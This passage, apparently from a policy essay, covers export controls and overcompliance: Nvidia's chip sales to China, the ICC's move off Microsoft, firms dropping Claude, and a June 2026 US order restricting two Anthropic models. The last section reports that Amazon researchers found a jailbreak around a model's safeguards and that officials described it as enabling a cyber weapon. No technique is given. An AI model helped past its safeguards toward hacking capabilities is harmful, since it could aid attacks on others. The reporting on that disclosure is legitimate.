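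Buyers who had left American suppliers to launch on Chinese rockets had no reason to return, since the ban they were avoiding is still in place. Many of the others had probably returned before the rules changed, if the revenue figures are right. Hoffner concludes that people overstate the damage from ITAR-free satellites. I think the evidence mostly supports that for the prime manufacturers, but less so for component makers, because a foreign company that has already paid to redesign its product around a non-American part has little reason to switch back.

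### Galileo

European governments began building their own satellite navigation system, Galileo, before anyone had cut off their access to GPS. The US military runs GPS, which is free for anyone to use. Until May 2000 it deliberately blurred the civilian signal, and it could still deny the signal in a particular region. European governments did not want their aircraft and power grids to depend on that decision, and they also wanted the industrial contracts. They approved Galileo's development in March 2002. The first test satellite was launched in December 2005 and the first public services began in December 2016, after the project had cost about €10 billion. In 2007 Washington announced that its next generation of GPS satellites would not be able to blur the civilian signal, but Europe kept building. Most new phones now use both systems, so Galileo gives Europe a backup to GPS. Hoffner cites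 Galileo as a sign that Europe's space industry was growing regardless of American export controls. That is true of the satellite export rules, but fear of depending on Washington was also one of the reasons for Galileo.

### Nvidia's chips, from restriction to permission

Since October 2022 the US has restricted sales to China of the most powerful AI chips, most of which Nvidia designs. The policy has some roots in AI safety. The Cairo Review's *A Costly Illusion of Control* traces it to "compute governance", the idea of controlling AI development through the hardware, and criticizes officials for turning a general worry about misuse into a policy against one country. The essay is openly hostile to the controls, but the history it gives helps explain why Beijing treats them as an attempt to hold China back and gives little weight to any safety purpose.

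Each time the United States tightened its chip export limits, Nvidia designed a weaker chip that complied with them. The H20 was the weakest of these. On 9 April 2025 the Commerce Department told Nvidia that the H20 now needed a licence, in an is-informed letter like the one Anthropic received fourteen months later. Nvidia had already sold $4.6 billion of H20s that quarter, and it took a $4.5 billion charge for inventory and orders it could no longer use. Three months later the administration reversed itself and assured Nvidia that it could resume shipments (Becher, *Trump Lifted the AI Chip Ban on China*).

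By then the Chinese government had become the obstacle to sales. In July 2025 regulators summoned Nvidia to explain alleged security flaws in the H20, which the company denied, and officials then discouraged Chinese companies from buying the chip. Nvidia sold only about $50 million of H20s in the quarter to October 2025. Colette Kress, its finance chief, blamed geopolitics and increasingly strong Chinese competitors.

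In December 2025 President Trump agreed to allow sales of the H200, a much more powerful chip from Nvidia's Hopper generation, in return for a 25% cut for the US government. The chips passed through the United States on their way to China so the government could collect its share as a tariff, as Technopolis News' *Nvidia halts H200 chip sales to China after Huang's exit* (2026) explains. Formal approval came in January 2026. Within four days, Chinese customs had told agents that the chips were "not permitted to enter the country", and officials had told companies not to buy them "unless necessary", according to Reuters reporting cited in Fintool's *China Blocks Nvidia H200 Imports Days After US Approval* (2026).

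Nvidia then had to guess which government would move next, with factories to book months ahead.

| When | What the governments did | What Nvidia did |
|---|---|---|
| April 2025 | US requires a licence for the H20 | Takes a $4.5bn charge |
| July 2025 | US promises licences; China questions the chip's security | Prepares to resume sales |
| January 2026 | US approves the H200; China blocks it at customs | Has more than 2 million potential orders in limbo |
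| Early March 2026 | US licences remain slow | Reportedly moves factory capacity to newer chips |
| Mid-March 2026 | US has licensed "many customers in China" | Restarts H200 production |
| August 2026 | China issues import licences case by case | Delivers the first sizeable batches |
| November 2026 | US restricts remote use of chips by Chinese companies | Stops shipping the H200 to China |

On 5 March, Reuters' *Nvidia Shifts to Next-Gen Vera Rubin Production After H200 Sales Blocked* (2026) relayed a *Financial Times* report that Nvidia had stopped making H200s for China. On 17 March Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, said "our supply chain is getting fired up" to make them again, according to Bloomberg's *Nvidia CEO Says Company Firing Up H200 Production for China* (2026). In July a senior Commerce official, Jeffrey Kessler, told Congress that there had been "minimal exports of any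 H200s to China so far", as quoted in AsiaOne's *US official says Nvidia has begun shipping powerful H200 AI chips* (2026). The first batches went out in August, but Nvidia still forecast no data-centre revenue from China, as Stan (2026) reported in *Nvidia ships first H200 chips to China*.

Nvidia sold $2.4 billion of licensed Hopper products to China in the three months to 25 October 2026, according to AsiaOne's *Nvidia stops shipping US-approved AI chips to China* (2026) and other reports. That was about 2% of its total revenue of $115.8 billion for the quarter. In the financial year to January 2025, China had accounted for 13% of revenue.

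### Did the buyers refuse, or their government?

Chinese companies' orders suggest that these figures don't reflect a loss of trust in an erratic supplier. Fintool put potential H200 orders in January at more than 2 million units, worth roughly $54 billion, or about $27,000 each. At that price, the $2.4 billion of actual sales would be about 90,000 chips, less than 5% of what customers apparently wanted. Potential orders overstate demand, since customers who expect a shortage ask for more than they need. But even if real demand was a quarter of the reported figure, official permission must have been the main limit on sales.

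The Chinese government's rules for the August deliveries support the same conclusion. The buyers were ByteDance and Tencent, two of China's largest internet companies. According to James (2026), in *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses*, each is understood to have had US licences for up to 100,000 H200s and had to keep most of them outside mainland China. A company that had lost faith in Nvidia would not go to the trouble of getting permission from two governments.

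Graylin and Rosenwasser (2026), in *Will the New Export Controls Shake the Foundations*, argue that Beijing held back the H200 to push demand towards Chinese chips, although the H200 was better than any of them. They take this as evidence that China isn't racing to build the most capable AI at any cost, but Beijing might equally have been making a long-term investment in that race. After April 2025, a Chinese official could reasonably think that any company relying on Nvidia might lose its supply overnight, and that Chinese chipmakers such as Huawei would improve faster with guaranteed customers. In the earlier buyer model, this means the government thought a cutoff was more likely than its companies did, or cared more about the cost of one, and made them act on its judgment.

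Some of the caution probably came from the companies themselves. Kress mentioned competition, and a company that has already rewritten its software for Huawei's chips has less reason to return to Nvidia's. The instruction not to buy "unless necessary" was also vague, and this kind of vagueness makes banks refuse too much business. A manager who buys H200s and then has to justify the purchase to an official takes a personal risk that a manager who buys Huawei chips does not. So some companies may have bought fewer H200s than Beijing would have tolerated. The sales figures don't distinguish this caution from the effect of official limits on imports.

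Huang said in October 2025, three years after the first controls, that Nvidia's share of China's advanced AI chip market had fallen from 95% to zero. He was campaigning against the controls at the time, and the figure leaves out smuggled chips and those that Chinese companies use abroad. Chinese buyers came back within a couple of months of both governments allowing it, but Nvidia then stopped selling.

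### Why Nvidia stopped, and the rule on remote use

Kress, by then interim chief executive, announced on 17 November that Nvidia was no longer shipping Hopper chips to China. She gave no reason and didn't say whether the halt was permanent (Reuters, *Nvidia stops shipping US-approved AI chips to China*, 2026). US approval still stood. Huang had resigned five days earlier over his personal conduct, and members of Congress were asking about smuggled chips. Also on 17 November, Nvidia set up a board committee on national security and export controls, to which its trade compliance staff would report (Bonifacic, *NVIDIA Establishes Export Control Committee Following Jensen Huang Resignation*, 2026). A Chinese analyst told the state-run *Global Times* that the committee might lead to "self-imposed restrictions" (Tao and Chi, *Nvidia rules out Huang's return, forms export compliance panel*, 2026).

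That analyst may well be right, despite the outlet. Giving up 2% of revenue to avoid a fight with Congress resembles the calculation banks made about small charities. But Nvidia may also have stopped because its customers had used up their Chinese import licences, or because it could use the factory capacity more profitably for newer chips. The board reinstated Huang on 23 November after Trump intervened, and lawmakers from both parties responded by demanding tighter controls (China Money Network's *Nvidia Reinstates Jensen Huang as CEO After Trump Intervention* (2026)). Nvidia's forecast for the quarter to January assumed no data-centre chip revenue from China.

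The day before Kress spoke, the Commerce Department issued a rule on the remote use of advanced chips. Chinese companies could not easily import the best Nvidia chips, but they could rent them in data centres in other countries. The rule, in force since 19 November, requires a licence for advanced chips in data centres that supply significant computing power to Chinese companies, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster (*BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access*, November 2026). ByteDance and Tencent now face conflicting policies, since Beijing wants most of their H200s kept abroad and Washington restricts what they can use there.

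The rule also shows that the switch to Chinese chips is incomplete. Moonshot, the company behind the Kimi models, expects the time between its major releases to double to a year or more if it loses all overseas access to Nvidia chips, according to unnamed sources in *The Business Times* (November 2026). A company with a good substitute would not face such a delay. Data centre operators now have a problem familiar to bankers, because they must decide how much computing power is "significant" and which of their customers are really Chinese. Some will probably turn away every customer with a Chinese connection.

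Buyers in friendly countries have had a milder version of the same experience. Chatham House's *AI export controls are not the best bargaining chip* (2026) calls Washington's recent chip policy "inconsistent and mercurial". In May 2025, for example, Trump scrapped a rule limiting chip sales across most of the world that President Biden had introduced only that January. Chatham House advises American allies to spread their digital infrastructure across several like-minded countries, but these allies have mostly kept buying from Nvidia because no other company can supply comparable chips in the same quantities.

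### The prosecutor's email

The International Criminal Court (ICC) in The Hague tries people for war crimes and similar offences. On 6 February 2025, after it issued an arrest warrant for Israel's prime minister, President Trump ordered sanctions against the court, and the Treasury soon listed its chief prosecutor, Karim Khan. Americans could no longer provide services to Khan without a licence. The court itself was not listed, but it relied on Microsoft software.

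In May 2025 the Associated Press reported, citing court staff, that Microsoft had cancelled Khan's email address and that he had moved to Proton Mail, a Swiss service. Many Europeans took this as proof that Washington could switch off a European institution. Microsoft replied that it had "at no point" ceased or suspended its services to the ICC, and that it had been in contact with the court throughout the process that led to the "disconnection" of the sanctioned official from its services.

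These statements are compatible. Microsoft denied cutting off the court, which the AP had not quite alleged, but did not deny that Khan had lost his account. Who decided to turn off the account is still disputed. In June the *New York Times* reported that Microsoft had helped to turn it off, and that the company said it had made the decision in consultation with the court. The court may have preferred losing one mailbox to putting its whole contract at risk. Neither side has published the correspondence.

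Closing Khan's account may have been overcompliance. The order barred services to Khan, and an email account is a service, so a cautious lawyer would have advised closing it. But when the US sanctioned four of the court's judges that June, Microsoft left their accounts open and told the *Times* that it had changed its policies. Either the first decision went further than the law required, or the second accepted a legal risk that the first had avoided. In both cases, the court's access depended on how a company in the state of Washington read an American order.

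### The court's move to openDesk

In late October 2025 the German newspaper *Handelsblatt* reported that the court would replace Microsoft's office software with openDesk, and the court confirmed it. OpenDesk is a package of open-source programs for documents, email, file storage and video calls, assembled by a company owned by the German government. The court's registrar, Osvaldo Zavala Giler, said the court had to reduce its dependence and strengthen its technological autonomy. Microsoft said it valued the court as a customer and saw nothing to stop it from continuing to provide services to the court.

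The decision came less than nine months after the sanctions and about five months after the email story, which is very fast for an international organisation. It was easy because the substitute already existed, after years of German funding, and the court has only about 1,800 workstations. openDesk is attractive for the same reason as an open-weight AI model, since anyone can run open-source software without the developer's permission. The court was also far more likely to be cut off than most customers, because the US government was sanctioning its staff by name. A German car company that read about Khan's email would put its own risk much lower, and would probably lose more by leaving Microsoft.

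Switching also takes much longer than deciding to switch. The German state of Schleswig-Holstein had been planning for years to leave Microsoft, and it still took about six months in 2025 to move more than 40,000 mailboxes to open-source software. Email is one of the easier parts, because staff also have to convert old documents, replace the small programs that depend on Microsoft software, and exchange files with everyone who still uses Word.

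It is too early to tell whether the court's choice will last, but Munich's experience suggests it might not. In 2003 the city voted to replace Microsoft's software with open-source programs, mostly for reasons of cost and independence, and it took about ten years to move some 15,000 computers. In 2017, after complaints about compatibility and a change of mayor, it voted to return to Windows. Munich had never faced a threat of losing access, and the inconvenience of using different software from everybody else eventually outweighed its reasons for leaving. The court has a stronger reason to put up with that inconvenience, at least while the sanctions last.

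## Companies that dropped Claude: banks in Hong Kong and US defence contractors

In 2026, two of the largest American banks cut off their Hong Kong staff's access to Claude, and a number of US defence companies told their employees to stop using it. Anthropic had never officially offered Claude in Hong Kong, so the banks were mostly complying late with an old rule. The defence companies faced a new ban with unclear limits, so their response is a better test of overcompliance.

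### Anthropic's rules on regions and ownership

Anthropic restricts its customers by location and by ownership. Its terms of service prohibit use outside a published list of supported countries and regions, which excludes mainland China and Hong Kong. Some Chinese companies got round this rule by using Claude through subsidiaries abroad, so Anthropic added the ownership rule on 4 September 2025.

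Anthropic's *Updating restrictions of sales to unsupported regions* (2025) extends the ban to organisations "whose ownership structures subject them to control from jurisdictions" where Anthropic does not permit its products, wherever those organisations operate. This includes any company "more than 50% owned, directly or indirectly, by companies headquartered in unsupported regions". A Singapore firm 60% owned by a Beijing company therefore lost access. OFAC uses a similar threshold, treating a company as sanctioned when sanctioned people own half of it or more.

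Anthropic's main reason was that the Chinese government can compel companies under its control to share data or cooperate with its intelligence services. It also feared that these customers would build applications for China's military, or catch up with American developers through distillation, which means training a model on another model's answers. OpenAI had begun blocking Chinese users of its programming interface in 2024, although Semafor's *Anthropic blocks sales of AI to Chinese firms* (2025) called Anthropic's restriction the first by a US AI company on sales to China. Basing the limit on ownership does seem to have been new.

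### Goldman Sachs and JPMorgan

Goldman Sachs was the first of these companies to drop Claude, in its Hong Kong office. On 28 April 2026 the *Financial Times* reported that the bank's Hong Kong staff had been unable to use Claude for a few weeks, either directly or through the bank's internal AI platform. According to The Standard's *Goldman Sachs bars Hong Kong bankers from using Anthropic AI source says*, Goldman had consulted Anthropic, read its contract strictly and concluded that its Hong Kong employees should not use any Anthropic product.

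JPMorgan Chase followed in June, removing Claude from the list of models that its Hong Kong employees could use. American Banker's *JPMorganChase blocks Hong Kong staff from using Claude* appeared the week after the June export order. The bank reportedly cited licensing and the terms of service, and it blocked Claude altogether, while the order covered only two models. This suggests that the order was not the direct reason for the block, though it may have prompted the bank to review its contract.

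The location rule, rather than the ownership rule, explains both decisions, since both banks are American. Reuters' *Goldman Sachs bars Hong Kong bankers from Anthropic AI use, FT reports* (2026) says that Anthropic's spokesperson told the *Financial Times* the company had never officially "supported" its models in Hong Kong. Until they stopped, the banks had been letting their staff use Claude in a place where Anthropic did not permit it.

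Some doubt remains because the contracts are private and large banks negotiate their own terms. A "strict" reading implies that a looser one was available. Goldman could perhaps have argued that the customer was a New York bank running Claude on its own platform, and that the employee's location didn't matter. That argument would have been hard to maintain once Goldman had asked Anthropic. Reuters' *Goldman cuts access to Anthropic's Claude for Hong Kong bankers, source says* also links the decision to banks' growing worries about data security, so general caution may have contributed.

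If any company was overcautious in Hong Kong, it was probably Anthropic. China bans American models on the mainland, but in Hong Kong the AI companies set the limits themselves, according to FStech's *Goldman Sachs 'stops bankers' accessing Anthropic's Claude models in Hong Kong*. Excluding a whole territory resembles de-risking by banks. Anthropic says it fears that Beijing controls the customer, which is hardly true of Goldman Sachs, although the Hong Kong authorities might still be able to demand data from an office there.

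A consultant quoted by American Banker urged all major US banks to follow the two. Banks with the same contract terms probably should. A bank that had negotiated different terms and copied JPMorgan anyway would be overcomplying, and outsiders couldn't tell.

### The Pentagon's quarrel with Anthropic

The US defence case began with a complaint that Anthropic was too careful. The Defense Department, which now calls itself the Department of War, had used Claude since 2024. Anthropic's terms for military customers allowed some uses that its ordinary terms did not, including offensive cyber operations, but prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare.

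In autumn 2025 the department asked Anthropic to accept "all lawful uses" instead. According to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), Anthropic agreed to drop most of its restrictions but kept those two. It argued that Claude could not yet carry out autonomous killing reliably, and that existing law did not anticipate the surveillance that AI makes possible.

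On 24 February 2026 the Secretary of War, Pete Hegseth, gave Anthropic three days to agree to supply Claude without restrictions. If it refused, he said, he would designate the company a supply-chain risk, or perhaps use the Defense Production Act to force it to comply. Together, the threats implied that Anthropic was both a danger to the military and indispensable to it. Anthropic refused on 26 February.

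The next afternoon President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology immediately, but gave agencies such as the Pentagon six months to do so. About 90 minutes later Hegseth announced on social media that no company doing business with the military "may conduct any commercial activity with Anthropic". The formal designation came on 3 March and reached Anthropic the day after. In the same week the department's chief information officer ordered staff to remove Anthropic's products within 180 days, and told contractors to confirm in writing by then that they had complied.

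The Pentagon objected to Claude's safety limits, so this restriction was not motivated by safety. The case is still useful because contractors had to work out what a vague ban covered, and they faced a severe penalty for getting it wrong.

### Three bans of different widths

Contractors had three texts to interpret, because the Pentagon used two different laws for the designation and Hegseth's post went further than either.

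| Measure | What contractors had to give up | What the courts did |
|---|---|---|
| Hegseth's post of 27 February | Any business with Anthropic | Blocked it on 26 March and ruled it unlawful in August |
| Designation under section 3252 | Claude in national security systems, such as those for intelligence, weapons or military command | Blocked it on 26 March and ruled it unlawful in August |
| Designation under section 4713 | Claude in anything used to perform a Pentagon contract | Refused to suspend it in April and upheld it in September |

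The government later conceded that no statute supported the ban on all commercial activity. But Hegseth never withdrew the post. When the judge in California, Rita Lin, asked government lawyers to agree to an injunction against that part of it, they refused.

Section 4713 is the one that still matters, and its reach is broad. Four technology trade groups explain in TechNet's *Consent Amici Curiae Brief of Industry Trade Associations in Support of Petitioner* (2026) that it covers how a contractor builds its products as well as what it delivers. Suppose a company sells the same logistics program to the army and to a supermarket chain, and its engineers use Claude to write the shared code. To satisfy the army, the company arguably has to stop using Claude on the supermarket's version too. That would be compliance, whereas also stopping its marketing staff from drafting advertisements with Claude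 would be overcompliance. Harder cases fall in between, such as code that Claude helped to write last year, which the company may no longer be able to identify.

In August Lin ruled that the government had unlawfully punished Anthropic for its public criticism. Anthropic cannot access or alter a model once the military has installed it, and the government had conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other "black box" AI model. A month later the federal appeals court in Washington ruled the other way on the section 4713 designation, two to one. Judge Gregory Katsas wrote that the department "reasonably feared that Anthropic might manipulate Claude's design" (Huamani, 2026, *Federal court says US government can label Anthropic a supply chain risk*).

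The two courts applied different laws, but the trade groups say the documents behind both designations were substantively identical. On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case, and the request was still pending in mid-November, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, thinks the full court will probably agree to rehear it. For now, the Pentagon can keep Claude out of its contracts, and contractors can use it for everything else.

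### Who stopped and who carried on

Federal agencies stopped fastest. The Office of Personnel Management blocked Claude on the day of Trump's post, and the Treasury, the State Department and others followed within days. The National Nuclear Security Administration told its teams to pause work that used Anthropic's models. Most of these agencies do no work for the Pentagon, so the designation did not require any of this. But the president had told them to stop, so this wasn't overcompliance in the usual sense, even though Lin later held that most of the agencies had acted unlawfully. Some agencies came back quickly. By mid-April, after Lin's injunction, the National Security Agency and NASA had reportedly begun to use Mythos, then Anthropic's newest model.

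The clearest reports come from small defence companies. Alexander Harstrick, whose firm J2 Ventures invests in them, told CNBC that ten of its companies had given up Claude for defence work and were replacing it, because they were "very strict in their interpretation of the requirements". Capital Brief's *Defence tech companies drop Claude after Pentagon blacklists Anthropic* relayed this within a week of Hegseth's post, when the companies had little more than social media posts to interpret. They acted early but gave up only the uses that section 4713 would soon prohibit.

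Lockheed Martin, the largest US defence contractor, said it would follow the government's direction and expected little disruption because it did not depend on any single AI supplier. Two days before the ban, Pentagon officials asked Lockheed and Boeing how much they relied on Claude, according to Axios' *Scoop* (2026).

The company most likely to have gone further than the designation required is an unnamed Anthropic partner with a contract worth millions of dollars a year. It switched to a rival model for its work for the Food and Drug Administration, which has nothing to do with Pentagon procurement. But Trump had told all agencies to drop Claude, so the partner may have been doing what its customer wanted.

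Lin's ruling also records that more than a hundred business customers contacted Anthropic in fear or confusion, and that several law firms sent alerts suggesting that defence contractors might want to reconsider their relationship with the company. These enquiries don't show that any customers cancelled, and Anthropic collected this evidence to show a court that it had been harmed.

Microsoft, Google and Amazon kept selling Claude through their cloud platforms, although they also work for the Pentagon and Hegseth's post, read literally, required them to choose. *Pentagon officially defines Anthropic as 'supply chain risk'* (O'Brien and Toropin, 2026) reports that Microsoft's lawyers studied the formal designation and decided that the company "can continue to work with Anthropic on non-defense related projects". *Tech giants say Anthropic tools will remain available for nondefense work* (2026)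 reports that Google and Amazon had reached the same conclusion by 6 March. The banks that turned away charities could also afford good lawyers, so the bigger difference is probably money. All three technology companies have invested in Anthropic and earn revenue from selling its models, so a narrow reading of the ban was worth a lot to them.

### Clarity, penalties and substitutes

The rule in Hong Kong was much clearer. Goldman had one contract to read and could ask the company that wrote it. Defence contractors had a cabinet secretary's post that conflicted with the formal notice, and the department didn't explain how the two fitted together. In late April the trade groups were still asking whether a cloud company that hosts Claude alongside dozens of other models counted as a "partner" of the military. Contractors also couldn't tell whether the ban would last. On 4 March, a day after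 the designation, the official who had written the case for it emailed Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, about a new contract and said "I think we are very close here".

The penalties differed even more. If Goldman had kept using Claude in Hong Kong, the worst likely outcome was that Anthropic would end the contract. Harstrick's companies had strong reason to be strict, because a small defence company that kept using Claude on a military project could lose its main customer, and a false written assurance to the Pentagon can count as fraud.

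Replacing Claude was probably easy for the Hong Kong banks, as The Standard mentions other mainstream models as the alternatives. Accounts from the defence industry conflict. Scientific American's *How exactly does the Pentagon evict Claude?* cites a source close to Palantir, which hosts Claude on secure military networks, as saying that swapping one model for another is simple, but adds that the hardest part comes afterwards. The trade groups said that replacing Claude would take at least six months in some cases, and that many of their members had found no workable substitute for certain tasks. They were arguing against the ban, so they had reason to stress the difficulty. Lockheed's remark about not depending on one supplier suggests that large contractors had already prepared to lose one.

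The theory predicts more overcompliance among defence contractors than among the banks on the first two counts, and perhaps on the third. The evidence points the same way, but the documented excess is small, perhaps partly because the period of greatest confusion was short. The formal notice arrived within a week of Hegseth's post, and Michigan Public's *Pentagon labels AI company Anthropic a supply chain risk* (2026) quotes Amodei's reading that the notice covered Claude only when used as a "direct part of" military contracts. Lin blocked the post itself less than four weeks after Hegseth wrote it. By contrast, the banks that dropped charities and small countries had years to do so.

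### What a dozen companies can prove

At most, the Hong Kong cases show that big banks may ignore a developer's regional limits for a while and then enforce them firmly, which doesn't support a claim about overcompliance. The defence cases do show that some companies will drop an AI product within days because of a government announcement with no clear legal force.

These reports don't show how common it is for companies to drop Claude. The US government counts more than 100,000 companies in the defence industry, and the public evidence on dropping Claude consists of one investor's remark about ten firms, one unnamed partner and general statements from trade groups. The reports are also selective, because a company that drops Claude may make the news, but one that reads the notice and changes nothing almost never does. The few companies known to have continued with Claude are famous ones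 that customers were asking about.

Anthropic could settle much of this from its own billing records, by comparing spending on Claude before and after 27 February at defence contractors and at similar companies with no military work. If a contractor does 30% of its work for the Pentagon and its spending falls by 80%, most of the fall is probably overcompliance. The only public figure is Anthropic's forecast to the California court that it would lose 50 to 100% of its revenue from defence contractors and related customers if all the measures took effect. The government replied that the company's valuation had risen, but Lin had blocked most of the measures by then, so neither the forecast nor the valuation measures what contractors would have done under the full ban.

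## The June 2026 export order on Fable 5 and Mythos 5

In March 2026 the Pentagon punished Anthropic for putting too many limits on Claude, and in June the Commerce Department restricted the company because it doubted that the limits on a newer model would hold. Greenberg Traurig calls the June order the first known US use of export controls against a specific frontier model, the industry's term for the most capable models.

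### The voluntary review that came first

On 2 June President Trump signed an executive order on advanced AI. It told federal agencies to set up a voluntary arrangement in which developers could give the government access to a new model up to 30 days before release, mainly so that officials could test its hacking abilities. According to S&P Global (2026), the government and developers could also choose "trusted partners" to receive the model early. The order expressly creates no licensing requirement. Axios' *Trump admin blocks foreign access to Anthropic's most powerful AI* (2026) attributes the lack of a licensing requirement to David Sacks, an adviser to Trump on AI, who thought licensing would favour the biggest labs.

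Agencies had until August to work out the procedures, and nobody had yet published a definition of the models the arrangement would cover. So Anthropic had no official process to follow when it launched Fable 5 a week later. It had still let the government, Britain's AI Security Institute and several private organisations test the safeguards. Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026) cites a source close to the company who said that Anthropic had notified officials of the launch several times and that they had not objected. Anthropic later claimed that the government had explicitly approved the launch, according to Axios' *They screwed us* (2026).

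### From launch to shutdown, 9 to 12 June

Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5 on Tuesday 9 June. Within days, researchers at Amazon found a way round some of Fable 5's safeguards and told Anthropic. Amazon has invested at least $13 billion in Anthropic and sells Claude through its cloud service. On Thursday 11 June, Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, mentioned the finding on a call with White House officials about something else, and they suggested telling the Treasury Secretary, Scott Bessent. *The week that changed AI* (Herrera and Nolan, 2026) reports that Jassy told Bessent the hacking abilities of all the leading models were a worry, including those from other labs. Axios reports that at least five other companies called senior officials that evening or the next morning.

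Accounts of Friday 12 June differ on how much warning Anthropic had. An official told Axios that the administration spent hours early that day trying to persuade the company to withdraw the model. A source at Anthropic said that the government called at 1 p.m. and gave the company 90 minutes to take both models down because of a "national security threat", without giving further details. Sacks wrote that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had refused to fix the problem or withdraw the model. Under either account, the 90-minute deadline was part of a request that Anthropic could legally refuse. The letter arrived at 5:21 p.m. and took effect immediately. Both models were off by about 10 p.m.

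Howard Lutnick, the Commerce Secretary, wrote that "until further notice, you must submit an application for an individually-validated license" before giving either model to any foreign person anywhere, according to the Bloomberg report in News Times' *Lutnick's letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026). He threatened criminal and civil penalties for breaking the order. Anthropic replied publicly that the "finding of a narrow potential jailbreak" did not justify recalling a product that hundreds of millions of people could use. A jailbreak is a way to get a model to do something its safeguards should prevent.

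### Three letters in eighteen days

Anthropic flew technical staff to Washington that weekend, and they met Commerce officials on Monday 15 June. By Tuesday the talks had stalled. By then, more than a hundred security and technology executives had asked the government to lift the order, according to Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic's AI Model Suspension Vexes Its Cyber, Tech Customers*. On 18 June two Democrats and two Republicans in the House of Representatives sent Lutnick twelve questions in their *Letter to Commerce Department on Frontier Model Export Controls* (2026), including what evidence the department had, whether unrestricted models had the same abilities, and who in the administration could decide to restore access.

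The second letter came on 26 June. Lutnick wrote that the talks had "yielded significant progress" and removed the licence requirement for giving Mythos 5 to the organisations on an attached list and to foreign employees of those organisations and of Anthropic. The list had more than 100 American companies and federal agencies, according to Bove (2026), in *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*. Fable 5 stayed restricted, although it has much stronger safeguards than Mythos 5. Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026) quotes Lutnick as reserving "the right to reevaluate and adjust the scope of license requirements". He could also change the list "at any time", so the organisations on it had no assurance of keeping their access.

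On 30 June a third letter told Anthropic that a licence was "no longer required" for either model, as Cyber Security News' *U.S. Lifts Export Controls on Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* (2026) reports. In return, according to The Next Web's *US lifts export controls on Anthropic's Fable 5, clearing the model's return*, Anthropic agreed to look for security risks and deal with them, help develop standards for future models and report malicious activity. Anthropic's own announcement also lists earlier access for government testers and a share of its computing power for government research. Fable 5 returned worldwide on 1 July.

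Many agencies helped end the restriction. Axios' *How the world's top AI models were revived* (2026) lists the national cyber director, the White House science office, the Treasury's chief information officer and the National Security Agency (NSA) among those in the technical talks. Far fewer seem to have had a formal say in imposing it. Jeffrey Kessler, the head of BIS, told a House committee in July that the first letter had not gone through interagency review and did not need to.

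### How the department applied export law to a running model

Lutnick relied on two provisions. Section 4817 of the Export Control Reform Act lets the Commerce Department place interim controls on emerging technologies that are essential to national security. Section 744.22 of the export regulations lets BIS require a licence when there is an unacceptable risk that an item will reach the military intelligence services of certain countries, including China and Russia. To use these provisions against Anthropic, the department had to treat the models as controlled items and a customer's use of them as an export. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) calls both steps novel.

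Model weights would have been the easiest thing to control, and the Biden rule whose chip limits Trump scrapped in May 2025 had also covered them. But customers never receive Claude's weights, so controlling them would have affected only Anthropic's foreign employees. Rozenshtein points out that those employees might include some of the researchers needed to fix the problem.

The department could also have tried to control the models' answers. The regulations define technology as information needed to develop or use other items, so an answer that helps someone build a controlled hacking tool might qualify. This theory fits the government's fear of cyberattacks best. But the letter restricted the models for all uses, including help with tax forms, and it didn't identify any controlled tools.

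In advisory opinions in 2009, 2011 and 2014, BIS took the view that cloud use is not an export. Mayer Brown notes that these opinions were still on the bureau's website when Lutnick wrote to Anthropic.

The Harvard Law Review essay compares a model to an ordinary program. BIS's deemed-export rule covers source code, which programmers write, but not object code, which computers run, even though engineers can laboriously reconstruct much of the source code from the object code. The essay argues that a model's answers likewise shouldn't all count as exports just because a rival can partly copy the model by collecting them. The legal comparison seems sound, but it may understate the practical risk. Anthropic was worried enough about such copying to ban Chinese-owned customers wherever they operate.

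The worldwide scope is harder to defend. Section 744.22 is about particular countries, but the order also covered Canada and Japan. The government could have argued that a narrower ban could be evaded because a Chinese intelligence officer can pose as a Canadian online, but Lutnick did not give this reason in his letter. The four members of Congress also asked whether the department had skipped a public notice that Section 4817 requires. Legion, a legal technology company with employees in Canada, sued on 23 June, arguing that the order exceeded the government's powers, while Anthropic chose to negotiate. The government lifted the order a week after Legion sued.

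The letter also made the law less clear for every other company. Mayer Brown warned that, on a broad reading, any company that sells AI over the internet to foreigners, or employs foreigners to maintain its systems, might need a licence. On a narrow reading, the department was concerned only about models with unusual hacking abilities. The firm suggested that BIS could publish technical thresholds so that developers would know which models worried the government.

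### What set off the order

The best-supported explanation is Sacks's public one, that somebody had found a way round Fable 5's safeguards. Anthropic confirmed it had reviewed a report by Amazon's researchers, and Amazon has not denied raising the matter with officials. The dispute is about how serious the finding was. Sacks described it as a jailbreak "allowing operability of a cyber weapon". Anthropic's tests found that several less capable models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and Moonshot's Kimi K2.7, could find the same software flaws. Amazon's report also included one demonstration of how to exploit a flaw, which every model Anthropic tested could reproduce.

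Anthropic ran these tests itself and had a strong interest in getting its product back. However, Katie Moussouris, who runs the security company Luta Security and had read the Amazon report, told Axios that the government's response seemed "way out of line" with its contents. Anthropic had given her the report, so her view is not fully independent. Anthropic also says that the Commerce Department's own testing centre, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, found both the original and the new safeguards extraordinarily strong.

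The other explanation is that the White House acted partly because it suspected that a China-linked group had gained access to Mythos. Albergotti (2026) reported this the day after the order in *White House's export limits on Anthropic linked to concerns about Chinese access*, citing one anonymous person. Albergotti could not establish which group it was, how it got in or how the White House found out. Anthropic said that officials never raised the subject when they discussed the order.

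A related story has more support. Herrera and Nolan cite a *Washington Post* report that officials had approved a list of 111 organisations to get Mythos, many of them abroad, and that Anthropic then told officials it had added about 50 more. One was a South Korean telecoms company that the administration suspected of ties to China. A source close to Anthropic confirmed part of this, saying the government had asked Anthropic weeks earlier to cut off a global telecoms company and that Anthropic quickly did so. Other outlets named SK Telecom, which said there was no basis for linking it to China. The *Post* also reported that the NSA was pressing for emergency export controls before Fable 5 came out.

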